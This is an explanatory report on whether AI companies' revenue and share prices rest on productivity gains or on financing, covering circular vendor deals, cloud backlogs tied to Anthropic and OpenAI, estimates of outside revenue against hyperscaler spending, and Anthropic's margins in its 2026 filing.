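# Whether AI revenue and technology share prices reflect productivity gains or financing conditions

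## What the question asks and how money moves through the AI industry

Companies that build and supply artificial intelligence report fast-growing sales, and investors have valued many of them on the expectation of much higher sales to come. Some economists and investors think customers pay because AI lets them do more with the same staff and money. Others think much of the spending exists only because lenders and shareholders have been willing to fund it, and would shrink if they stopped. The answer matters even to people who own no technology shares. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts whom the US Federal Reserve surveyed for its November stability report named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Their worries included complex AI-related financing and the chance that a slowdown in AI earnings would drag down the whole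 stock market.

### The route of one dollar

Suppose an insurance company subscribes to an AI assistant that helps its clerks settle claims. The subscription money goes first to an AI developer, a company that trains and sells AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Running a model takes many specialised chips, which the developer mostly rents from a cloud provider. The provider may be a hyperscaler, one of the few very large firms that own data centres worldwide (mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta). It may instead be a neocloud, a younger company such as CoreWeave that rents out AI chips it has usually bought with borrowed money. Cloud providers buy their chips from chip makers, mainly Nvidia. The economics writer Smith (2025) describes the same chain in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*

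Suppose, for illustration, that the developer keeps 40 cents of a customer's dollar for staff, research and any profit, and pays 60 cents to the cloud provider. The provider spends 20 cents on electricity, buildings and staff, and 40 cents on chips. The developer, cloud provider and chip maker then report combined sales of $2.00, although the customer paid only $1.00. Anyone who adds up AI revenue across the industry has to remove this double counting. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* does so for companies that build applications on top of someone else's model, subtracting the fees they pass on to the developer. The relevant figure is outside revenue, which is the money that customers other than AI developers, cloud providers and chip makers pay for AI.

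In practice, these payments happen in the reverse order. The cloud provider pays Nvidia for chips, builds and equips the data centre, and then rents out the capacity for years. The insurer's dollar arrives last, if it arrives at all. Until then, someone has to finance the spending with debt, which the company must repay with interest, or with equity, which gives investors a share of ownership but no promise of repayment.

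Equity investors put money into the industry mainly through AI developers. Venture capital funds supplied much of this equity at first, and the public can now supply it too. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that Anthropic's shares closed up 17% on their first day of trading in November 2026. Suppliers also put in equity. The market research firm IDC (2026) notes that Nvidia, OpenAI's main supplier of AI chips, committed $30 billion to OpenAI's $110 billion financing in February 2026. This is a circular investment, in which a supplier invests in, lends to or provides a guarantee for a customer that then buys from it.

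Cloud providers do most of the borrowing. Hyperscalers long paid for their data centres with cash from their other businesses, such as advertising and online retail. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, which counts Oracle as a hyperscaler, puts their capital spending at about $380 billion in 2025 and expects it to roughly double in 2026, putting it on course to exceed the cash from their operations. Neoclouds have no older business to draw on, so they borrow from the start, sometimes using their chips as collateral.

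A separate company outside the chain can also take on debt. In June 2026, according to Chicago Booth, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one set of assets, to raise $35 billion of debt. The vehicle buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose lease payments service the debt, but the debt stays off Anthropic's books. If the payments stop, the vehicle sells the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall between the sale proceeds and the outstanding debt. Part of the insurer's dollar therefore passes through Anthropic to bondholders.

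Long contracts tie all these parties together, and each party treats the same contract differently. A developer that promises to rent capacity for ten years takes on a compute commitment. The cloud provider reports that promise as backlog, meaning sales it has contracted but not yet delivered. A lender reading the provider's accounts may treat the backlog as evidence of future cash, according to Chicago Booth. If the developer cannot pay, all three lose what they expected from the contract at the same time.

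### The vocabulary, with one server

A small example can explain the basic terms. A cloud company buys a server full of AI chips for $300,000, using $100,000 from its owners and a $200,000 bank loan at 10% interest. It expects the server to last five years. Electricity and staff cost $30,000 a year. The company rents the server out for $150,000 a year, and the insurer's assistant runs on it. The example ignores tax and assumes that the company repays the $200,000 only at the end.

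| Term | Meaning | In the example, first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | What customers pay for the goods and services they receive in a period | $150,000 |
| Capital expenditure | Spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, which companies charge against profit over several years | $300,000 |
| Profit | Revenue minus the period's costs, including depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its assumed useful life | $150,000 − $30,000 running costs − $60,000 depreciation − $20,000 interest = $40,000 |
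| Cash flow | Money in minus money out. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure | $100,000 from operations − $300,000 = −$200,000 |
| Market value | Share price times number of shares | 10,000 shares at $50 = $500,000 |
| Productivity | Output per unit of input, usually per hour worked | The insurer's clerks settle 10 claims an hour, up from 8: a rise of 25% |

In its first year, this company makes a profit of $40,000 but its free cash flow is minus $200,000, and both figures are correct. In the second year it buys no server, so free cash flow rises to $100,000 while profit stays the same. Profit also depends on a guess about how long the server will be useful. If it turns out to be useful for only three years, depreciation should have been $100,000 a year and the company made no profit, but its cash flow is unchanged.

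Market value is even less directly tied to the business. If the shares trade at $60 tomorrow, the company's market value rises by $100,000, but the company receives no money. The server company's books don't show the clerks' productivity, because the clerks work for someone else.

CoreWeave's results look good or bad depending on which of these measures one uses. According to *Jensen Huang is back, but his departure exposed something* (Jacobides, 2026), the company more than doubled its revenue in the quarter to September 2026. It made $207 million in operating profit (profit before interest and tax) but incurred $846 million in net interest expense, about four times as much.

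### Four questions

"Is the AI boom real?" runs together at least four questions, and they can have different answers:

1. Does the money come from outside the industry?
2. Does it cover the full cost of the service?
3. Do the buyers gain more than they pay?
4. Do share prices follow from plausible future cash at a reasonable discount rate?

The first is about where a payment started. Chicago Booth suggests that investors in AI debt ask who ultimately supplies the cash flow, which is often hard to tell from one company's accounts. When a developer pays its cloud bill, the money may have come from subscribers or from last year's share sale, and the cloud provider books it as revenue either way. The source can be unclear even when the customer is outside the industry. Smith observes, in a post reprinted by Asia Times, that when many start-ups sell mainly to other start-ups, investors' money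 can inflate their revenues without anyone colluding or breaking a law.

Revenue from outside the industry can still fall short of costs. A developer's full cost includes running the model for each customer, training the next model, and paying its staff and financiers. A cloud provider has to recover the price of its chips before they go out of date. According to Jacobides, a promise from Nvidia can help get a data centre built, but repeat business at prices that cover equipment, electricity and financing is what justifies building another.

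The third question is about the customer, and the sellers' accounts are little help in answering it. A buyer gains whatever it earns or saves by using AI, minus the price, but that gain may end up with somebody else. Jacobides cites a managing director at a consultancy who had seen the price of market research jobs fall by 80% or more, which benefits the client but has lost the consultancy a line of business. Where all the firms in a market can make the same saving, competition pushes them to pass some of it on in lower prices, so the work gets faster but profit margins shrink. A large gain to the economy could therefore add little to any firm's profit.

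The fourth needs a little arithmetic. A share is a claim on cash that a company will produce in future, and investors prefer cash now. The discount rate is the yearly return they demand for waiting and for the risk. Cash of amount C that arrives in t years has a value today of

C / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate. At 5%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today. At 10% it is worth about $39. AI companies promise most of their cash far in the future, so a modest change in r can move their value a great deal with no change in the technology or its customers. This is one way in which financing conditions reach even a company that has never borrowed.

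The other half of the calculation is how much cash AI could plausibly bring in. Jacobides reports an estimate by Greg Emerson and colleagues at the BCG Institute that, to support the data centres now planned, customers outside China would have to be spending roughly $2.6 trillion a year on AI by 2030. Businesses would pay $1.8 trillion of that, including roughly $940 billion on top of their existing IT budgets. Emerson and colleagues expect that as AI gets cheaper, people will find enough new uses for it to support this spending. Jacobides remarks that this is a lot to ask of companies that often buy AI to reduce their spending.

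### Why "real or financed" is a false choice

The four questions can easily have different answers. AI can be useful even if there is a bubble, though people often treat evidence of either as evidence against the other.

A useful product can sell below cost. Suppose the assistant saves the insurer $150 per clerk each month, and the developer charges $100 for a service that costs $130 to provide. The insurer gains $50 and the developer's investors lose $30. The combined gain is $20, so the service is worth having, and the developer might one day raise its price or cut its costs. If the saving were only $110, the insurer would still subscribe because it would gain $10, but the two sides together would lose $20 a month, and only the investors' subsidy would keep the service running. The developer's revenue is $100 in both cases, so revenue growth alone does not show which case applies, and the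 second and third questions need separate evidence.

Borrowed money can also pay for a profitable sale. Smith's example is General Motors, which has a financing arm that lends customers money to buy its cars. That lending is not evidence that people don't want cars. Similarly, Nvidia can earn a profit on chips that a neocloud buys on credit, and the neocloud may have a reliable customer to rent them. But if lenders change their minds, Nvidia could sell fewer chips next year.

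A sound company can also be overpriced. The server company above has the same tenant and the same $40,000 of profit whether the market values it at $500,000 or $5 million. Share prices can also change much faster than a company's customers do. Thompson (2026) reports in *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* that Nvidia's market value fell by nearly 40% between October and mid-November 2026.

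The dot-com boom of the late 1990s is a well-known precedent for a mixed answer. According to Arab News' *The AI bubble’s shaky math*, Wall Street took the losses when the boom ended, while the economy kept the fibre-optic cable and the higher productivity. Chicago Booth draws the narrower lesson that the networks became indispensable even though many of their first owners' financing arrangements did not survive. For the present boom, CFA Institute's *The Two AI Stories* (2025) describes real productivity gains in data-rich sectors alongside a growing share of reported growth that depends on circular financing. SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia’s Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big* (2026) argues that a bust would require usable supply to grow faster than paying demand and financing to stop covering the gap. On that account, the technology could keep improving during a crash.

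### The two positions in brief

Smith makes the case that the money is mostly sound. He distinguishes two kinds of deals that are both called circular. In round-tripping, two companies buy advertising from each other and both report higher revenue, though neither has earned anything. In vendor finance, a supplier helps a customer buy something it needs. In the post that Asia Times reprinted, Smith puts Nvidia's relationship with OpenAI in the second group because the revenue flows one way and OpenAI needs chips for the service it sells. He adds that Nvidia can raise money more cheaply than OpenAI can, so it makes sense for Nvidia to help finance the purchases. He concludes that such deals are unlikely to be "funny money".

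On the other side, Rana Foroohar's *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (Financial Times, 2026) considers what would happen if the "Jenga tower" of Nvidia's vendor financing collapsed. *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2026) criticises Nvidia's plan, announced in August 2026, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure with a group of large investment firms. Lenders like proven cash flows, predictable use and collateral that keeps its value. The post argues that if AI data centres offered these, lenders would fund them without a specially assembled consortium or the chip maker's direct involvement. It therefore treats the need for such help as evidence that spending has outgrown what customers can or will finance in the ordinary way.

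Although the two sides reach different conclusions, Smith also sees risks in the deals. If OpenAI's business fails, Nvidia loses a major customer and the value of its stake at the same time. He expects the web of investments to leave the industry less exposed to the failure of any single AI company but more exposed to a crash in AI as a whole.

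## How much AI revenue comes from outside the industry

The web of investments that Smith and Foroohar disagree about needs money from outside it. Measuring that outside revenue requires treating the whole industry as a single company and excluding sales between its parts. Accountants call this consolidation, and they do it whenever a group with many subsidiaries publishes one set of accounts.

### Consolidating the accounts

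Suppose end customers pay an AI developer $10 billion in one year, and the developer's suppliers invest another $8 billion in it. The developer spends all $18 billion on cloud services. The cloud provider, expecting more business, buys $25 billion of chips.

| Company | Reported sales | Who pays | Outside revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer | $10 billion | End customers | $10 billion |
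| Cloud provider | $18 billion | AI developer | 0 |
| Chip maker | $25 billion | Cloud provider | 0 |
| Total | $53 billion | | $10 billion |

The $8 billion appears in nobody's sales, because it is an investment, but it pays for 44% of the cloud provider's revenue.

Adding up revenue along any supply chain counts intermediate sales more than once, as happened with the insurer's dollar, so the gap between the 53 and the 10 does not mean that four-fifths of the industry's revenue is fake. The total also depends on which companies own which parts of the chain. If the cloud provider designed its own chips, most of the $25 billion sale would drop out of the total, even though customers would pay the same amount.

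The developer receives $10 billion from customers and spends $18 billion, and its suppliers cover the $8 billion difference by investing in it. If they stop investing, the developer has to find other investors, charge more or cut its cloud bill. A gap like this is normal in a young company, so whether it narrows over time matters more than how large it is in any one year. If customers pay $20 billion the next year and the developer spends $24 billion, customers cover 83% of its spending, up from 56%.

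The cloud provider also spends more than it receives, $25 billion against $18 billion. That comparison means less, because the provider will collect rent on the chips for several years, but it still needs cash to cover the $7 billion difference.

Real developers differ widely on this test. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, so it spent about $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and a large shareholder. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so it spent about $1.03 per dollar.

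### What the large companies reported

The developers' suppliers are much bigger companies, and most publish detailed accounts. But no accounting rule defines "AI revenue", so each company reports a related figure. Microsoft's cloud computing business, Azure, competes mainly with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. All three sell AI alongside storage, databases and other services that companies were renting long before the AI boom.

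The table below covers the quarter to 25 October 2026 for Nvidia and the quarter to 30 September for the others. The revenue figures for Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft come from the companies' own releases (NVIDIA; Amazon, 2026; Meta, 2026; Microsoft, *FY27 Q1*), and Alphabet's come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Microsoft has only just begun to give Azure's revenue in dollars. That figure and Microsoft's capital expenditure come from 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). The other capital expenditure figures come from 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* for Amazon, Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026) for Alphabet, and EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) for Meta.

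| Company | Revenue, $ billion (growth on a year earlier) | Nearest figure to AI revenue, $ billion | Capital expenditure, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 115.8 (+103%) | Data centre: 107.6 (+110%) | Mainly a supplier of it |
| Amazon | 201.9 (+12%) | AWS: 46.0 (+39%) | 75.9 |
| Alphabet | 127.6 (+25%) | Google Cloud: 30.7 (+103%) | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 92.3 (+19%) | Azure: 33.2 (+48%) | 45.2 |
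| Meta | 64.6 (+26%) | None; advertising: 63.1 (+26%) | 34.9 |

The four hyperscalers spent $207 billion on long-lived assets in one quarter. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together brought in $110 billion, much of it from services unrelated to AI. Nvidia's data centre sales came to almost the same amount, but adding the two would repeat the mistake of the 53. The hyperscalers buy much of what Nvidia sells, and those purchases appear again in the last column.

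Whether the rest of Nvidia's chip sales count as outside revenue depends on who buys the chips. A cloud company is inside the industry, whether it is a hyperscaler or a neocloud, but a bank or government laboratory that buys a server for its own use is an outside customer. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius as the places where Nvidia's newest racks are already running, and all of them rent out computing. The research group Epoch AI estimates how ownership of the world's AI chips is split between hyperscalers and others, using Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital expenditure figures. Its *Methodology* (2026) lists Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle as the largest owners. Even a small error in the estimated split matters, because each 5% of Nvidia's data centre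 sales that goes to end users would add about $5 billion of outside revenue a quarter.

Some cloud revenue also comes from inside the industry. Amazon's list of customers that signed new AWS agreements during the quarter includes OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Oracle, as well as Verizon and NATO. Cloud providers also rent computing capacity from one another. 格隆汇 reports that Microsoft spent less than planned in the quarter partly because some third-party capacity arrived late. When Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud and rents them to a developer, the neocloud, Microsoft and the developer all earn revenue from the same hour of computing.

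### How much of today's cloud revenue comes from two developers

Microsoft is the only one of the three that has to publish what it earns from a leading developer, because its stake in OpenAI makes OpenAI a related party under accounting rules. MZ (2026), who spent most of nine years at Microsoft selling Azure and still owns Microsoft shares, found the figure in the notes to the company's annual accounts. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which was 11.2% of revenue from Microsoft Cloud, a wider category than Azure that includes online office software. Some of the money came from a revenue-sharing agreement, so OpenAI paid Microsoft less than that for computing.

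That leaves almost nine-tenths of Microsoft's cloud revenue coming from everyone else. Growth is more concentrated, though how much more is disputed. A widely repeated claim is that OpenAI accounted for 69% of the growth of Intelligent Cloud, the Microsoft segment that then contained Azure. MZ found that this figure comes from dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 bill of $17.2 billion by the segment's growth of $24.8 billion. But this calculation treats the whole bill as new, and OpenAI was already spending billions with Microsoft in 2024. After allowing for this, MZ estimates OpenAI's share of Microsoft's cloud growth in the latest financial year at between 20% and 46%. The range is wide because Microsoft did not publish OpenAI's spending for the year before, and because the share depends on whether growth is measured for Azure alone or for the wider cloud business.

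Google Cloud probably depends more on AI developers than Microsoft does. The bank UBS estimates that they will supply 27% of Google Cloud's revenue in 2026, and MZ calculates that, if so, they supplied roughly 40% to 53% of its growth over the past year. Outsiders cannot check these estimates the way they can check Microsoft's figure.

Critics who think the cloud companies have few real customers besides OpenAI and Anthropic are wrong about current sales. Their case is stronger for sales growth, and strongest for the future sales that the companies have already arranged.

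### Backlog rests on the same two customers

At the end of September 2026, Microsoft had a backlog of $677 billion in undelivered sales, AWS had $578 billion and Alphabet had $568 billion. Oracle, whose quarters end a month earlier, had $664 billion, according to Moadel (2026) in *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*. The four backlogs total almost $2.5 trillion.

Parekh, in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, cites a finding by The Information, a technology news site, that contracts involving Anthropic and OpenAI made up more than half of cloud companies' backlogs when these totaled $2 trillion. Estimates for each company circulated in the spring of 2026. They are less reliable than audited figures, but readers can compare them with later disclosures, including the minimum spending listed in Anthropic's IPO filing (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing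 locks in $276B for three clouds*). Advisor Perspectives (2026) gives OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog.

| Cloud provider | Backlog, autumn 2026 | Spring estimate of the developers' share | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | 49%, both developers | OpenAI was 45% in February; Anthropic's minimum of $44.9 billion is about 7% of the autumn total |
| Oracle | $664 billion | 54%, OpenAI alone | |
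| AWS | $578 billion | 51%, both developers | Anthropic's minimum of $110.0 billion is 19% of the autumn total |
| Alphabet | $568 billion | 43%, Anthropic alone | Anthropic's minimum of $121.3 billion is 21% of the autumn total |

Microsoft's two sources agree well, but Alphabet's do not, probably because the two sides of the deal count different things. According to Sean, Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, and leaves this out of its table of obligations. With that included, Anthropic's commitments would equal 43% to 48% of Alphabet's backlog. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's total also includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake.

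Evans (2026), in *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion*, argues that this worry is overdone because critics ignore how diverse each provider's customers are. He has a point, since even if half of the backlog vanished, the rest would be worth over $1 trillion. The providers would also keep the customers who supply most of their revenue today, but they are building data centres to serve the full backlog.

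### Why a backlog is a promise

Commitments between AI companies cancel out when the industry's accounts are consolidated, just as sales between them do. OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft is an asset for Microsoft but an equal obligation for OpenAI, so it brings in outside money only if OpenAI's own customers pay OpenAI. Those customers' commitments are much shorter. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic is bound to its computing contracts for years, while its customers can leave at any time. The analyst Brent Thill made the same point about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, saying "they actually have to do well to pay the bill" (quoted in Advisor Perspectives).

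Some of the promises are fairly strong. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. But the cloud providers have to deliver the capacity first. Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract for which Microsoft has not delivered, so Sean describes the minimums as money that the cloud providers can count on but do not yet have.

Most of the revenue is also more than a year away. About 30% of Microsoft's backlog, or roughly $200 billion, should become revenue within twelve months, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. On the buyer's side, Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that only $70.7 billion, or 8%, falls due in the year after September 2026.

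MZ estimated from Amazon's accounts how late the money arrives. In June 2025 AWS had a backlog of $195 billion, and the contracts had an average of 4.0 years left to run, weighted by value. A year later it had $496 billion and 6.4 years. Multiplying the backlog by the average years left gives 780 for 2025 and 3,174 for 2026. Dividing the difference, 2,394, by the extra $301 billion of backlog gives an average of about eight years for the new business. A ten-year contract that a customer uses evenly would have an average of five, so the new customers must plan to do most of their spending near the end.

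The calculation is rough because it assumes the old contracts did not change for a year. Under a much harsher assumption, MZ still gets about seven years. MZ also calculates that a ten-year contract with an eight-year average would bring in only about half a percent of its value in the first year. For a $100 billion contract, that is $500 million, compared with $10 billion if spending were even. This seems too low for Anthropic, whose bill for computing and infrastructure across all its suppliers was already $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and MZ warns against reading the curve as a forecast for the company. The general pattern matches what MZ saw as a salesperson. Customers signed for the largest total they could get approved, because the discount depended on it, and the plans behind the contracts always started small and ended big.

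Customers have paid for very little of this backlog in advance. In June 2026 Amazon held $24.9 billion in advance payments, including some for Prime subscriptions. That total was equal to 5% of the AWS backlog. For CoreWeave, *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) reports a backlog of $132.5 billion in September and advance payments of $10.0 billion, or about 8%.

In theory, a customer that uses less than it promised pays the shortfall. In MZ's experience, both sides usually expected to fold the shortfall into the next contract, because the relationship was worth more than one invoice. At the end of 2025, in the quarter when OpenAI added $250 billion to its Azure commitment, Microsoft began to mention "potential renegotiation of commitments" in its notes on backlog. MZ considers renegotiation more important to watch for than default. It would do less damage, but investors would still never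 see part of the backlog they had treated as future revenue.

### Revenue that is hard to classify

Advertising is the largest unclear case. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising and says AI helps its apps choose which posts and ads to show. In the third quarter it showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, according to EconoTimes. At Google, clicks on ads rose 8% and the price per click rose 4%. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years.

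The advertisers are mostly outside the industry, but they are paying for advertisements, so by a strict definition none of their spending is AI revenue. A looser definition would count whatever they spend because of AI, but measuring that requires knowing what Meta and Google would have sold without it. Meta's quarterly advertising revenue rose by about $13 billion from a year earlier, and Google's search revenue by about $7 billion. AI could account for anywhere from none of that growth to all of it, which would be about $20 billion a quarter, or $80 billion a year. Neither extreme is likely. Advertising also grows with the economy, and both companies were improving their systems with older kinds of machine learning well before the present boom.

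The answer matters more for Meta than for the others, because Meta has no large cloud business through which to recover its $34.9 billion of quarterly capital expenditure. Its operating income fell by 37% while revenue grew by 26%, though legal settlements account for some of the drop (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

Office software raises a similar problem. When a software company adds an AI assistant to a package and raises the price, some customers pay more because they want the assistant and others because they can't get the package without it. Where customers can choose between versions with and without AI, the price difference is a fair test. Microsoft's revenue from online office software for businesses grew by 17% in the third quarter while the number of users grew by 5%, so revenue per user rose by about 11%. Possible reasons are AI upgrades, other upgrades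 and ordinary price rises.

Microsoft's figures also put a ceiling on revenue growth from AI in office software. Microsoft Cloud's quarterly revenue grew by about $15 billion over the year, and Azure accounts for nearly $11 billion of that, which leaves about $4 billion for everything else, including office AI. The figures should become clearer as Microsoft moves from charging per user to charging for use, because a company that pays each time an assistant does a task has at least decided that it wants the task done. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that the number of customers using its Copilot assistant on those terms grew by more than 75% in one quarter.

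A company's use of its own chips produces no revenue. Google designs AI chips called TPUs, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. When Google uses TPUs to answer a search query, the cost appears in its capital expenditure, and the only money from outside is what advertisers pay. Epoch AI counts such chips as belonging to the company that designed them, but notes that this will need revisiting because Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside buyers such as Anthropic. Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside AWS from late 2027, according to 鲍. Both changes will turn internal transfers into reported sales, which will raise the industry's total revenue. Revenue from outside the industry will rise only if the buyers, unlike Anthropic, are end users.

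### An estimate for late 2026

Outside revenue can be estimated as a range if the guesses behind it are stated. The figures below are third-quarter 2026 amounts multiplied by four, excluding advertising.

| Source of outside revenue | Low, $ billion a year | High, $ billion a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 54 | 68 |
| OpenAI | 50 | 50 |
| Other AI that cloud providers sell to outside customers | 20 | 80 |
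| AI in Microsoft's office software | 4 | 16 |
| Nvidia chips that end users buy for themselves | 0 | 43 |
| Total | 128 | 257 |

Anthropic's high figure is all of its revenue. Its low figure excludes its five largest customers, in case all of them are inside the industry. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue. Excluding all five probably removes too much, but customers from inside the industry are likely to be among Anthropic's largest.

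OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A figure of $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier because investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue upwards to compare it with Anthropic's, which includes sales made through cloud companies. OpenAI's own figure excludes such sales. The lower number is the right one here because the cloud companies' sales have a separate row.

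That row is the weakest part of the estimate. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together took in about $39 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier, or $157 billion at a yearly rate. MZ's ranges for Microsoft and Google suggest that perhaps 50% to 70% of the growth came from customers other than the big developers. AI's share of that portion is a guess, and the table uses a range of a quarter to three-quarters. The office software row is based on the assumption that AI accounts for between a quarter and all of the growth in Microsoft's cloud revenue outside Azure. The chip row is based on the assumption that end users buy up to a tenth of what Nvidia sells to data centres.

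The estimate leaves out smaller developers, subscriptions to Google's Gemini assistant, and any AI services that cloud and software companies were already selling a year ago. These omissions lower the estimate, but it may also count some of Anthropic's sales through cloud companies twice, which would raise it. It also counts start-ups as outside customers even when they are spending venture capital, so some of the revenue still depends on investors' willingness to fund them.

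The four hyperscalers' capital expenditure of $207 billion a quarter comes to $830 billion a year. Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon's budget also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If at least three-quarters of the total is for AI, the four companies' AI spending is between $620 billion and $830 billion a year. This excludes Oracle and the neoclouds.

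Multiplying one quarter's spending or revenue by four gives a higher figure than the calendar-year total. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, but its annualized third-quarter spending is just over $300 billion. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion, roughly half its annualized third-quarter revenue.

In the autumn of 2026, outside customers were paying for AI at a rate of about $130 billion to $260 billion a year, and four companies were spending at a rate of $620 billion to $830 billion a year to build for it. That revenue equals 15% to 41% of the spending. Counting all the growth in advertising at Meta and Google as AI revenue would raise the top of that range to a little over half.

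Revenue from outside customers could not have paid for this year's construction even if electricity and salaries had cost nothing. The hyperscalers' older businesses, lenders and shareholders are paying for most of it. The industry will not necessarily lose the difference, because the chips will earn money for several years and sales are growing fast. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second quarter and the third.

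## Whether AI developers earn more than their services cost

Growing sales help an AI developer cover its costs only if each extra dollar of revenue costs less than a dollar to earn. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic came close to covering all its costs, while OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar of sales. How to interpret these results depends on which costs one counts.

### Three measures of profit

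An AI developer has large computing bills for both training, which builds a new model, and serving, which runs the finished model to answer customers' requests.

| Measure | Calculation, $ million | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving margin (accountants call it gross margin) | 100 − 30 for serving | 70, or 70% of revenue |
| Operating margin, after training and staff | 70 − 75 for training and research − 25 for sales, offices and other staff | −30, or −30% of revenue |
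| Cash flow from operations | −30 + 15 of staff pay in shares + 10 that customers paid in advance | −5 |

This developer charges more than three times what it costs to serve a request, but it still loses $30 million. If sales doubled while training and staff costs stayed the same, it would make $40 million. If it also had to double its spending on training and research to keep up with rivals, it would lose $35 million. A developer that charged less than its serving costs would lose more money with every new customer.

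Serving costs also depend on how busy the chips are. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) explains that a model reads a prompt in one pass but writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips must read the whole model from memory for each token. Providers run many requests together so that each read serves all of them. A server that costs $40 an hour costs 10 cents per request if it handles 400 requests in that hour, and 20 cents if it handles 200. A fall in demand would therefore cut revenue and raise the cost of each remaining request.

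### Anthropic's accounts

The most useful figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it sells shares to the US public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November. US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, but Rijo notes that the 2026 figures are unaudited.

The table combines figures from Rijo, Sacra, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) with 2025 figures from Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). The first-quarter row is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

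| Period | Revenue, $ billion | Computing and infrastructure, $ billion | Computing as a share of revenue | Operating profit or loss, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 160% | −8.1 |
| First quarter 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72% | −1.7 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48% | +1.0 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% | −0.6 |

For more than a year, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its computing costs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that the company spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. It made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, its first in the six quarters that the filing covered.

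Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that the third quarter partly reversed this. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter and computing costs rose by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Anthropic blames the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs "significantly more" than capacity under its long-term contracts, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. If the short-notice computing had cost 12% less, Anthropic would have broken even.

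Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit, which was $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or 15% of revenue. This excludes the donation charges and about $1.0 billion of other items, mainly staff pay in shares. Excluding the donation charges is reasonable if they do not recur, and excluding only those would leave a margin of about 8%. Excluding share pay is harder to defend, because a company that stopped giving its staff shares would have to pay them more cash.

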